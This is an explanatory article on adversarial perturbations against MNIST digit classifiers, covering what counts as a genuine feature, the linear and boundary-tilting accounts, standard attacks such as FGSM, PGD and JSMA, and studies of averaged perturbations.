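# Spurious shape cues and genuine features in neural network digit classifiers under adversarial perturbation

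## Digit classifiers, adversarial perturbations, and what counts as a genuine feature

A digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of a single handwritten digit to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Most modern ones are neural networks, which are layered functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Good classifiers get fewer than one in a hundred unaltered images wrong. The same networks give wrong answers, sometimes with high confidence, when someone makes slight pixel changes chosen to fool them, even though a person still reads the original digit.

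A high test score does not show what a digit classifier has learned. The network may respond to whatever makes a 4 a 4, to patterns that happen to accompany 4s in its training images, or to both, and all three can produce the same answers on ordinary test images.

### MNIST and the networks people train on it

Most of the experiments on this question use MNIST. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges that accompanies the data, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. About half come from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. The creators shrank the original black-and-white digits to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced the grey edges. They then placed each digit with its centre of mass in the middle of the frame, which matters further on.

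The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people recognise essentially all MNIST digits, and that researchers now widely consider the set too easy. That easiness is useful here because if a network's answer changes on an image that everybody reads as a 4, bad handwriting can't explain the change.

An image enters the network as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, with 0 for blank paper, 1 for full ink and greys in between. LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* describes a simple design with one hidden layer of perhaps 15 units between the pixels and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to give the unit's activation for that image. The final layer takes weighted sums of these activations, again with biases,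 to produce ten raw scores called logits, one per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other nine. If an image of a 4 gets a logit of 9.1 for class 4, 6.0 for class 9 and lower logits for the other classes, its margin is 3.1. A negative margin means the classifier chose the wrong class.

In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, so the design does not reflect which pixels are neighbours. LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, pointed out that the pixels could be presented in any fixed order without affecting the outcome of training. A convolutional network builds in the layout by connecting each first-layer unit to only a small patch of the image, say 5 by 5 pixels. All units in one "feature map" share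 the same 25 weights and one bias, so they respond to the same pattern at different places. A pooling layer then discards some of the exact position, for instance by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. In an example from the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, 20 such maps need 520 parameters, while a fully connected first layer of just 30 units needs 23,550.

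LeCun suggests that the deeper layers might recognize a 7 by the endpoint of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the endpoint of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. This describes a 7 well, but it is only what a designer hopes the network will learn, since training rewards correct answers however the network reaches them. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* plots the 20 filters that one trained network learned and reports that many have clear light and dark regions, but that beyond this it is difficult to see what they are detecting.

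The classifiers' accuracy is not in dispute. LeCun and colleagues list test error rates of 12% for a plain linear classifier, 4.7% for an early network with 300 hidden units, 0.95% for the convolutional LeNet-5, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks from 2012.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a pixel change of limited size, chosen to change the classifier's answer while people still read the same digit. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) treat finding one as an optimisation problem, seeking the smallest distortion that keeps every pixel within its legal range and gives some wrong class a higher probability than the correct one. Other experiments fix a perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, and count how many test images the classifier still gets right when an attacker may use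 the whole budget.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, and three are in common use: the largest change to any single pixel, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the number of pixels changed. The same perturbation can be small by one norm and very large by another.

| Change to a 28 by 28 image | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed |
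|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| One blank pixel goes to full ink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten blank pixels go to full ink | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

Ten pixels of ink are about enough to draw a short, thick bar across the open top of a 4, which many people would then read as a 9. The bar has a Euclidean length of 3.2, barely more than that of a pale haze over the whole image that leaves the digit unchanged. None of the three norms measures what people see, so a person has to look at the image to judge whether it still shows the same digit.

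Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They held a trained network's weights fixed and used an optimiser to look for the smallest change to the pixels, measured by Euclidean length, that would produce a chosen wrong answer. For fully connected MNIST networks with about 1.6% test error, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is a Euclidean length of about 1.7 (0.06 × √784), the same as turning three blank pixels black, but spread over the image.

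Two of their comparisons made the result hard to dismiss as ordinary fragility. When random noise was strong enough to make the digits barely readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including ones with different layers or different training images, so a quirk of one network's weights is unlikely to explain the result.

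The effect persists with newer software. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network to 98.63% accuracy, then attacked it with perturbations that limited how much any pixel could change. Accuracy fell to 75.14% with a limit of 0.10, 32.47% with 0.15 and 0.41% with 0.30. In their illustrated example, the network classified a 7 correctly with probability 0.9986 before the attack, but as a 1 with probability 0.71 after it. The exact figures deserve little weight because this is a teaching study of a single network trained for only two passes over the training set.

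*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded from the early findings that even classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. This goes further than the evidence. A successful perturbation shows that something other than the digit's identity can change the classifier's decision, but it doesn't rule out features inside the network that track that identity. For example, a network could contain a good detector for closed loops and still misclassify a digit because a hundred faint grey pixels together outweigh the detector's output.

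### Three tests for a feature

To find out which of these is the case, one needs a criterion for a good detector. A genuine feature, as the term is used here, is an internal response, meaning the activation of a unit or of some combination of units, that passes three tests:

1. **Stability.** The response stays when the digit's identity stays, however else the image changes.
2. **Change.** The response changes when the identity changes.
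3. **Dependence.** The decision depends on the response: force it to a different value, leave the rest of the network alone, and the margin moves.

A spurious shape cue is a pixel pattern in the image, rather than something in the network. It raises a class's score even though adding or removing it doesn't change the digit people read. A response that follows such a cue must pass the dependence test, because otherwise the cue would do no harm. In a different kind of failure, a response passes the first two tests but fails the dependence test, which means the network computes something sensible but does not use it.

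The digits 4 and 9 make the best worked example. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained tiny networks to distinguish five pairs of digits. The most demanding pair was 4 and 9, which required between 12 and 24 hidden units, compared with four for 0 and 1.

Many people write a 4 with an open top. Such a 4 can have the same upright stem as a 9, and both digits have ink running across the middle, as the cross-bar of the 4 or the underside of the loop of the 9. They differ at the top, so a response to "closed top" is a candidate genuine feature. To test stability, we can thicken the strokes of the 4, slant it or shift it by a pixel, and the response should stay low. To test change, we can draw the bar that closes the top, and the response should rise sharply. To test dependence, we can run the network on a 9, force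 the response down to the value it had for the 4, and see whether the lead of class 9 over class 4 shrinks.

Closure is only a candidate for a genuine feature separating 4s from 9s, because some people write their 4s closed, with a pointed top. Readers still see a 4, presumably from the straight sides and the cross-bar that sticks out past the stem. A feature that responded to closure alone would get these 4s wrong, so one that really tracked the digit's identity would have to combine closure with something else. Kumar names the cross-bar as the most important difference between the two digits, based on maps of influential pixels for single images. That claim needs more support, because the maps involve no intervention and a 9 has ink in much the same place.

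The pixels along the top of the loop are dark in most 9s and blank in open 4s, so a unit that adds up the ink there will separate the two classes well and respond to a properly drawn bar. But thirty pixels at one-tenth grey add up to as much as three pixels at full ink, so a faint smudge that no reader would take for a stroke can raise the unit's activation as much as a thin piece of real stroke would. The unit responds when the digit's identity changes, but it also responds when the identity stays the same, so it fails on stability. A single unit can therefore contain both the intended detector and the spurious cue, which makes it hard to sort units into good and bad.

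### A predictive cue that fails

Ink at a typical position can also be a cue, and centring can create one. Suppose, using round numbers, that an open 4 has 100 pixels' worth of ink, and a 9 is the same figure with ten more along the top, nine rows above the centre of mass. The extra ink raises the centre of mass by 10 × 9 / 110, or about 0.8 of a row. Centring then moves the whole digit down by about one row, so the foot of the stem ends up lower in the frame. In data like these, ink in that bottom row predicts "9" in both the training set and the test set, because both went through the same processing.

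The cue still fails as a genuine feature. Shifting a 4 down by one row makes the cue appear, though the digit is the same. The cue also stays absent when the top of a 4 is closed without re-centring the image, which changes the digit. The only test still open is whether the network depends on the cue, and that varies between networks. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel in the cue's row, so it can pick up the cue directly. Pooling in a convolutional network blurs the cue without necessarily removing it.

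Some evidence suggests that differences in position this small affect trained classifiers. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how MNIST's creators had processed the images and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. They report, without giving a figure, that training on correctly centred images gave substantially worse results on the standard test set. This shows that the classifiers are sensitive to position, but not that any network uses position to tell 4 from 9.

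### Four notions that often get merged

Writers on this subject tend to slide between "spurious", "non-robust", "invisible" and "not in the training data". The words mean different things.

A feature is spurious if it can appear or disappear without changing which digit the image shows. It is non-robust if it predicts the class on ordinary data but stops doing so after a small adversarial perturbation, so whether a feature is non-robust depends on the norm and budget of the attack. The sum of grey values in the gap is both spurious and non-robust. The low foot of the 9 is spurious, but it is robust to an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1, because that is too little to erase a black stroke end or draw one. An attacker who can change three pixels completely can do either. A network that withstands small perturbations can therefore still rely on spurious cues.

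Whether a perturbation is invisible depends on human eyesight, and many adversarial perturbations on MNIST are visible. Tabacof and Valle found that their MNIST distortions were larger and easier to see than those for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A budget of 0.30 produces obvious grey patches, which people see but disregard. MNIST also contains patterns that few people are likely to have noticed. Yadav and Bottou discovered that a slight defect in the old resampling code had left faint periodic patterns inside the thick strokes of digits, with a period that depends on the size of the original image. If that size correlated with digit class, the patterns would give a network information about the class. It is unknown whether any network uses them, but they are an example of a cue that could be hard to see, spurious and present throughout the training data.

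Absence from the training data may help explain why a network misclassifies an image, but it does not settle whether the pattern behind the answer belongs to the digit. Many perturbations look like a grey haze over the normally blank background, which is foreign to MNIST. A 4 drawn in dots is also foreign to MNIST, yet it has every property that makes it a 4. The low foot is spurious even though it appears in the data.

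### Whose reading counts

All of these definitions depend on the digit people read, and "true class" here means only the label people give. This works for most MNIST images but causes problems for ambiguous ones. The best network in Neural Networks and Deep Learning misclassified 33 of the 10,000 test images. One of these is officially labelled 8, but the book describes it as looking more like a 9, which is also how the network classified it. The score counts this as an error, and the margin is negative because it is computed from the label, yet it is hard to say what the network did wrong.

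When readers split evenly between 4 and 9, there is no fact about whether a small change has preserved the digit's identity, so neither the stability test nor the change test applies. A margin near zero is then arguably the right response, and it is easy to push that margin to one side. The tests need images on which people agree both before and after the edit. Clean MNIST has plenty of images that people agree on, but agreement is harder to get after editing. Gradually closing the top of a 4 produces intermediate images on which readers disagree, and large perturbation budgets can do the same. For such images, it makes sense to record the share of people who read each digit alongside the network's scores, because a single "true class" would hide the disagreement.

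## How small pixel changes add up to a different digit

An attacker who can change all 784 pixels can use the faint-smudge effect across the whole image, rather than only in the gap at the top of a 4. For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, a few lines of algebra give the size of the effect.

### The linear account

Suppose a classifier only has to separate 4s from 9s. It multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and outputs "4" if the score is positive. For an image of a 4, this score is the margin. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η. The score shifts by w·η whatever the image shows, with or without a bias term.

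If no pixel may change by more than epsilon, the most damaging perturbation, η = −epsilon·sign(w), moves every pixel by the full epsilon, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score, and the total drop is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

For example, suppose all 784 weights have size 0.05, with mixed signs, and the margin is 3. With epsilon at 0.1, each pixel lowers the margin by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. The margin falls to −0.92, and the classification changes from 4 to 9. An epsilon of about 0.077 would have been enough.

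If a coin toss sets each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The margin of 3 is more than 21 standard deviations away, so random changes of this size almost never flip the answer. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could add heavy noise to digits and still get many correct answers, while a much smaller, deliberately chosen change reduced accuracy to zero.

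The calculation so far ignores that a pixel must stay between 0 and 1, so a blank pixel can only gain ink and a fully inked one can only lose it. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to where the ink is, these limits prevent half of the attacker's pixel changes. The shift at epsilon 0.1 drops to 1.96, and the 4 remains a 4. The attacker can still flip it, but only with an epsilon of 3 / 19.6, or about 0.153, which is twice the epsilon needed without the limits. The limits also explain why many MNIST perturbations add grey to the background and fade parts of the strokes.

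The best attack on the same weights depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. With a limit on Euclidean length, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, and in this example (again ignoring the pixel limits) a length of about 2.1 is enough. With a limit on the number of pixels, each full switch between blank and ink moves the score by 0.05, so the attacker needs 60 switches. Real classifiers have very unequal weights, so an attacker can choose the pixels with the largest weights and change fewer of them.

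### Three attacks on real networks

Close to any given image, a network with hidden layers usually behaves much like a single weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which a chosen output changes as that pixel changes. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, can also compute this gradient.

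Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, together with an attack that follows from it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by epsilon in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that x′ = x + epsilon·sign(gradient).
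4. Cut any pixel outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the best attack. For a deep network it relies on the gradient staying much the same across the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many short steps:

1. Start at a random point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
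3. Pull back any pixel that is now more than epsilon from its original value, or outside 0 to 1.
4. Compute a fresh gradient at the new point and repeat for a set number of steps.

An attack by Papernot and colleagues limits the number of changed pixels instead. It uses a saliency map, an image that scores each pixel by its estimated influence on a chosen output, and goes by the name of Jacobian-based saliency map attack:

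1. Choose a target class, such as 9, and compute how fast every class's output changes with every pixel. The table of these rates is the Jacobian.
2. Give a pixel the score zero if more ink there would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, multiply the target's rate of increase by the others' combined rate of decrease.
3. Turn the highest-scoring pixel to full ink.
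4. Recompute the map and repeat until the target class wins or the pixel allowance runs out.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains that few single pixels meet both conditions in step 2, so in practice the attack scores pairs of pixels. A reverse version removes ink instead of adding it. If the attack may change up to 4% of the pixels in an MNIST image, the formula in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives about 15 rounds of two pixels each.

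The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the attack's original success rate as 97%, with changes to 4.02% of the input on average. That is about 32 pixels, the number that *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) gives for MNIST. Changing 32 pixels from blank to full produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 5.7. This is a large change, since filling in ten pixels can close the top of a 4. The success rate counts only the network's answers, so it doesn't show that people still read the original digit in all of those images.

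### What the attacks do to accuracy

The first test of FGSM on MNIST used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% on images perturbed with an epsilon of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this a fair perturbation size because MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", and people can easily read the altered digits.

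At the same budget, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deep maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear model's higher error rate is evidence against the view that the effect is a by-product of depth.

Those results are from 2014. In 2026, Hummel and colleagues ran both gradient attacks at seven perturbation budgets on the small convolutional network described earlier, which collapsed under PGD. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01.

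| Largest pixel change | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.58% | 97.67% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 95.03% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 75.14% | 84.62% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 60.20% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 27.89% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 1.72% | 1.31 |

The gap between the two attacks gives a rough test of linearity. If the network were linear over the whole permitted range, FGSM's single step would be close to the best attack and PGD's 20 steps would gain little. This is nearly true at a budget of 0.02, where FGSM lowers accuracy by 0.96 percentage points and PGD by 1.05. At 0.15, FGSM lowers it by 38 points and PGD by 66. The linear approximation is therefore good very close to the image but only partly right at the budgets where most answers change.

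The PGD figures look stable, since five random starts at 0.15 gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. At 0.30, 20 steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel from 0 to the limit, so a longer run might do slightly more damage, though there isn't much accuracy left to lose. Rounding the attacked images to 16 grey levels raised accuracy at 0.15 to 46.56%, but the attack didn't account for the rounding.

Two more results from the 2014 experiments support the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 progressively further along its FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's ten logits. The curves consisted of straight pieces, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. This was a single image, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. They also tested two other classifiers on images designed to fool the maxout network. One was linear, and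 the other was strongly non-linear, with units that respond only near particular stored points. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the non-linear classifier, the agreement was 54.3%. Deep networks seem to share a good part of their mistakes with a linear classifier trained on the same data.

### Why more pixels are not enough

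Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear classifier will have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the margin also grows with the number of pixels. In the worked example, the epsilon that flips the answer is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 3 / 39.2. Redrawing the digit at twice the width and height, with weights of the same size, makes the sum four times as large. The margin also becomes four times as large, because four times as many inked pixels contribute to it, so the ratio does not change.

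In one experiment, researchers enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and added a little noise. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation needed to make them misclassify 99% of the test digits had a Euclidean length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. In both cases, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

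In one constructed problem, a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100 by 100 images with random noise on the left half, but the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half. Moving an image in the direction of the weights far enough to change the classifier's answer turns a black right half white, which makes the image a real member of the other class.

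On MNIST, the weights that separate 3s from 7s look much like the average 3 minus the average 7. Perturbations along these weights are smooth and easy to see. Tanay and Griffin contrast them with the faint, noise-like perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs, and argue that linearity alone can't explain the faint ones.

The arithmetic of the scaling argument is correct, but the comparison with photographs changes both the classifier and the data at once. MNIST perturbations also tend to be visible, even when they fool a deep network.

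For a fair comparison within MNIST, the fully connected networks of Szegedy and colleagues failed completely at a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.7, compared with 4.6 for the SVM. Some of that difference must come from the task, because a ten-class network can be pushed toward any of nine wrong answers and the SVM toward only one. The linear account leaves any remaining difference unexplained, because it gives no reason for the sum of the weights to be so large compared with the margin.

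### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin explain this effect in terms of the decision boundary, the set of images on which two classes tie. They start from the nearest centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its weights are the difference between the two averages. Its boundary lies midway between them, and an image needs a large, visible change to cross it.

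A classifier can have extra weight on a pattern that hardly varies among real digits, such as ink in a corner that is nearly always blank. This weight barely changes the scores on real digits, because the pixel values in that corner are almost always near zero. But an attacker can add ink there, and the extra weight then changes the score. Geometrically, the extra weight tilts the decision boundary so that it still separates the data but runs close to them.

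The deviation angle measures the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, the distance from either average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of this angle. At 0 degrees it is half the distance between the averages, and at 83 degrees it is about an eighth of that. The tilt can have almost no effect on accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along the tilting direction than across it, and tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of 0.2% of the data.

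Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on the 3s and 7s by varying regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small but allows some training errors. With strong regularisation, the deviation angle was about 4 degrees. With weak regularisation, it reached 83 degrees, the weights looked like random noise, and much smaller changes crossed the boundary. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. At the weak end, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. They therefore suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks also come from overfitting.

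Their further experiments cast doubt on that suggestion. When they rescaled each pixel by its variability before training, test error fell to 1.2%, yet the angle was about 86 degrees, and changing pixels that don't touch the digit could flip the answer. When they rescaled the data so that every direction varied equally, test error was 1.5%, and a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip the answer. These classifiers were extremely fragile but did not do badly on the test set. The tilt therefore matters, but it can occur without overfitting in the ordinary sense.

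The two accounts are compatible. The linear account explains how small changes add up, why random noise fails and why a single gradient step has such a large effect. Tilting explains why the total can be large compared with the margin. But for deep networks on MNIST, the only evidence for tilting is an analogy with linear classifiers, and nobody in this exchange measured a deviation angle for a deep network.

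### How the boundary lies around a digit

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial images as rare pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding random noise to 125 adversarial MNIST images per classifier, 100 times each at every noise level. Moving all the images out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the original distortion. Adversarial images therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points, although the regions around the unaltered digits were even more stable.

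Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions in more detail in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on, keeping all pixels within their limits. Most of their report concerns CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but an appendix repeats the work on 500 MNIST test digits. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks when the perturbation follows the first, third, fifth or tenth direction found.

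| Data and Euclidean length | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, length 2 | 1.77% | 47.91% | 83.54% | 93.55% |
| MNIST, length 4 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.05% | 32.74% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.25 | 1.91% | 5.72% | 7.62% | 10.48% |

Along the nearest direction, a change of length 2 on MNIST does about as much damage as one of length 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Since a colour image also has more values, the MNIST change is about 16 times as large per value. On CIFAR-10 the tenth direction is nearly as harmful as the first, while on MNIST it is almost harmless at the same length.

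The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST digits, while for every CIFAR-10 image it reached 50, where the researchers stopped it. They attribute the difference to MNIST images lying so close to the pixel limits, and simple algebra supports this explanation. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, a permitted change can only raise the 0s and lower the 1s, so two permitted changes never have opposite signs at the same pixel. They can therefore be at right angles only if they have no pixels in common, which means each new direction must use pixels that the earlier ones left unchanged. Real digits have grey edges, which loosens this rule, but the number of directions found on MNIST still reflects the pixel limits as well as the network.

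The same reasoning applies to the space between the directions. Paiton and colleagues mixed the directions at random and looked for the boundary along each mixture. With six directions on MNIST, the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range 90% of the time. In the pure black-and-white case, a mixture is permitted only if all six parts have a positive sign, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening. Their main finding, that the boundary stays close throughout large continuous regions, therefore fits CIFAR-10 much better than MNIST, where most adversarial images lie in thin regions between the boundary and the pixel limits.

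Some earlier counts of adversarial directions on MNIST are less reliable than they look. Two studies made their directions perpendicular and then clipped pixel values to the allowed range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedures on 100 digits, no pair of directions was still perpendicular. Their own distance measurements seem more reliable, since the distances varied less between networks trained from five random starts than between individual digits.

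### A theorem about untrained networks

The measurements cover particular networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a general result in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, but for untrained networks with random weights. The proof applies to networks with two classes, a fixed number of layers, and input values between −1 and 1. The number of channels (values per position) must not grow too much from layer to layer, and the activation function must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU function because it has a sharp corner.

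Under these assumptions, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the network's answer, and the length of the step does not grow with the size of the image. The proof makes the linear account rigorous. The output is at most some constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. Moving that distance against the gradient lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

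If most input values are well away from zero, the step is also tiny relative to the image, but MNIST digits are mostly blank, so this doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't require the altered pixels to stay within their allowed range. Its constants are unspecified, so it can't predict a figure like the length of 2 in the table. The condition on channels is also hard to reconcile with MNIST networks that go from a single grey value per pixel to 20 or more feature maps.

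The theorem is still relevant to the dispute about overfitting, because an untrained network has not fitted any data. It is not evidence against tilting itself, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random weight vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the difference between two class averages. A random linear classifier therefore starts with a deviation angle close to 90 degrees. Training may then reduce the tilt only as far as the training images require, but this is a conjecture, and the theorem does not cover trained weights.

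## What the perturbations contain: parts of digits, or patterns people do not use

The linear account explains how many small pixel changes add up to a new answer, but it applies to any set of weights, so it doesn't explain what the changes depict. Suppose a perturbation makes a classifier label an open 4 as a 9. The perturbation might contain a pale bar across the top, which is part of a 9 but too faint for a reader to treat as a stroke. It might instead darken places where 9s in the training set tend to have slightly more ink, such as the foot of the stem. This extra ink predicts the class, but no reader uses it. Or the pattern might have nothing to do with 9s and work only because of one network's weights. A single perturbation can also combine all three.

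### Averaging until a shape appears

A perturbation computed from one network often looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that recognisable shapes lie under the noise, and that each network's perturbation contains only fragments of them. If the noise differs from network to network and the shape doesn't, averaging should suppress the noise and fill in the shape. Their procedure has four steps:

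1. Take m networks trained for the same task.
2. For each network, make n copies of the image x and add different random noise to each copy.
3. Attack every copy and keep the resulting perturbation.
4. Average all m × n perturbations: V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ), where Vᵢ is the perturbation from network i and Nᵢⱼ is the noise on its copy j.

For MNIST they trained 100 networks with the same convolutional design but different random starting weights. They used the first ten test images of each class, with 20 noisy copies of each image per network, which gave 2,000 perturbations per image. They used three attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start, and they limited its change to 0.2 per pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses an optimiser to look for a change of small Euclidean length. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision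 boundary of a linear approximation to the network.

The averages showed that untargeted attacks, which can succeed with any wrong answer, mostly produce a negative of the original digit, removing ink along its strokes. Menn and colleagues call this masking. Targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen class, tend to add parts of that class, an effect they call generation. On MNIST, untargeted attacks also produced some shapes of other digits. The averaged BIM perturbation for a 1 contained a blurred 4, and a CW perturbation contained a clear 7. This makes sense because a 1 needs extra strokes to become almost any other digit.

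To measure how recognisable the erased digits were, they reversed the sign of each perturbation, rescaled its contrast and gave it to a 101st network. The table shows how often that network classified it as the original digit, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

| Attack on MNIST | Perturbation from one network | Average over 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 18% | 57% |
| CW | 46% | 44% |
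| DeepFool | 17% | 68% |

Averaging helps a great deal for BIM and DeepFool but does not help for CW, whose perturbations were already clean. On CIFAR-10, the single-network perturbations scored no better than guessing, so the shapes seem easier to detect with digits than with colour photographs.

This test has a weakness, though, because another network scores the perturbations. A perturbation that lowers the logit of class 4 will usually raise it when reversed, whether or not the pattern looks like a 4. Networks trained on the same images also share many responses. A high score in the table could therefore come from a visible 4 or from a predictive pattern that people would ignore. The only test with people used ImageNet photographs. Participants shown the averaged BIM perturbation picked the original object's label from 20 options 80.7% of the time. For MNIST, the claim that people can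 recognise the shapes rests on the published pictures.

### What averaging hides and what it can create

Averaging perturbations across networks preserves what they have in common and suppresses the rest. Suppose each network's perturbation has a shared part and a private part unrelated to those of the other networks. Averaging over 100 networks leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the Euclidean norm of the private part to a tenth (1/√100). A shared stroke with one-third the norm of the private part would therefore have more than three times its norm after averaging. The averaged picture would show mainly the stroke, even though the private part made up most of each original perturbation.

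Some real shapes may also disappear. There are several ways to turn one class into a very different one, and if the additions differ between networks, they cancel out. Menn and colleagues say this is why they used closely related classes, such as hen and cock, for their targeted attacks on photographs.

On MNIST, the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, which gives a typical Euclidean length of 5.6 (0.2 × √784). Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with perturbations of length only about 1.7. The average therefore describes how the networks respond overall across a neighbourhood much wider than the distance to an adversarial image, and it could lose fine patterns that matter close to the digit. Menn and colleagues ran a control without added noise only on ImageNet, where it still produced recognisable, though less distinct, shapes.

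Averaging can also bring out patterns that depict nothing. In the earlier paper *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Menn, Feng and Lee used one network and averaged perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, and a faint checkerboard emerged. Stronger noise made it more obvious and changed its period. They suspected it was a known artefact of convolutional networks. All 100 MNIST networks had the same design, so averaging over them would not remove an artefact of that design.

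Clipping pixel values to the valid range can by itself create a digit shape in the perturbation. On a pure black-and-white digit, a valid perturbation can only darken white pixels and lighten black ones. If every pixel changes, reversing the signs of the changes reproduces the digit exactly, even if their sizes are random. For this reason, Menn and colleagues did not clip their perturbations. This removes the artefact, but some of the perturbed images may then contain pixel values that no real image can have.

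Even if a perturbation contains a genuine shape, that shape may not be what changes the classifier's answer. In the earlier worked example, with 784 equal-sized weights and a limit of 0.1, the whole perturbation lowers the margin by 3.92. A pale bar covering 30 pixels at the top of the 4 accounts for only 0.15 of that. On ImageNet, Menn and colleagues tested this by applying only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, which lowered accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The part outside the outline covered a larger area but lowered accuracy only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. This shows that location matters, but not that shape does, because the test counted everything inside the outline as a human-identifiable feature, including any noise.

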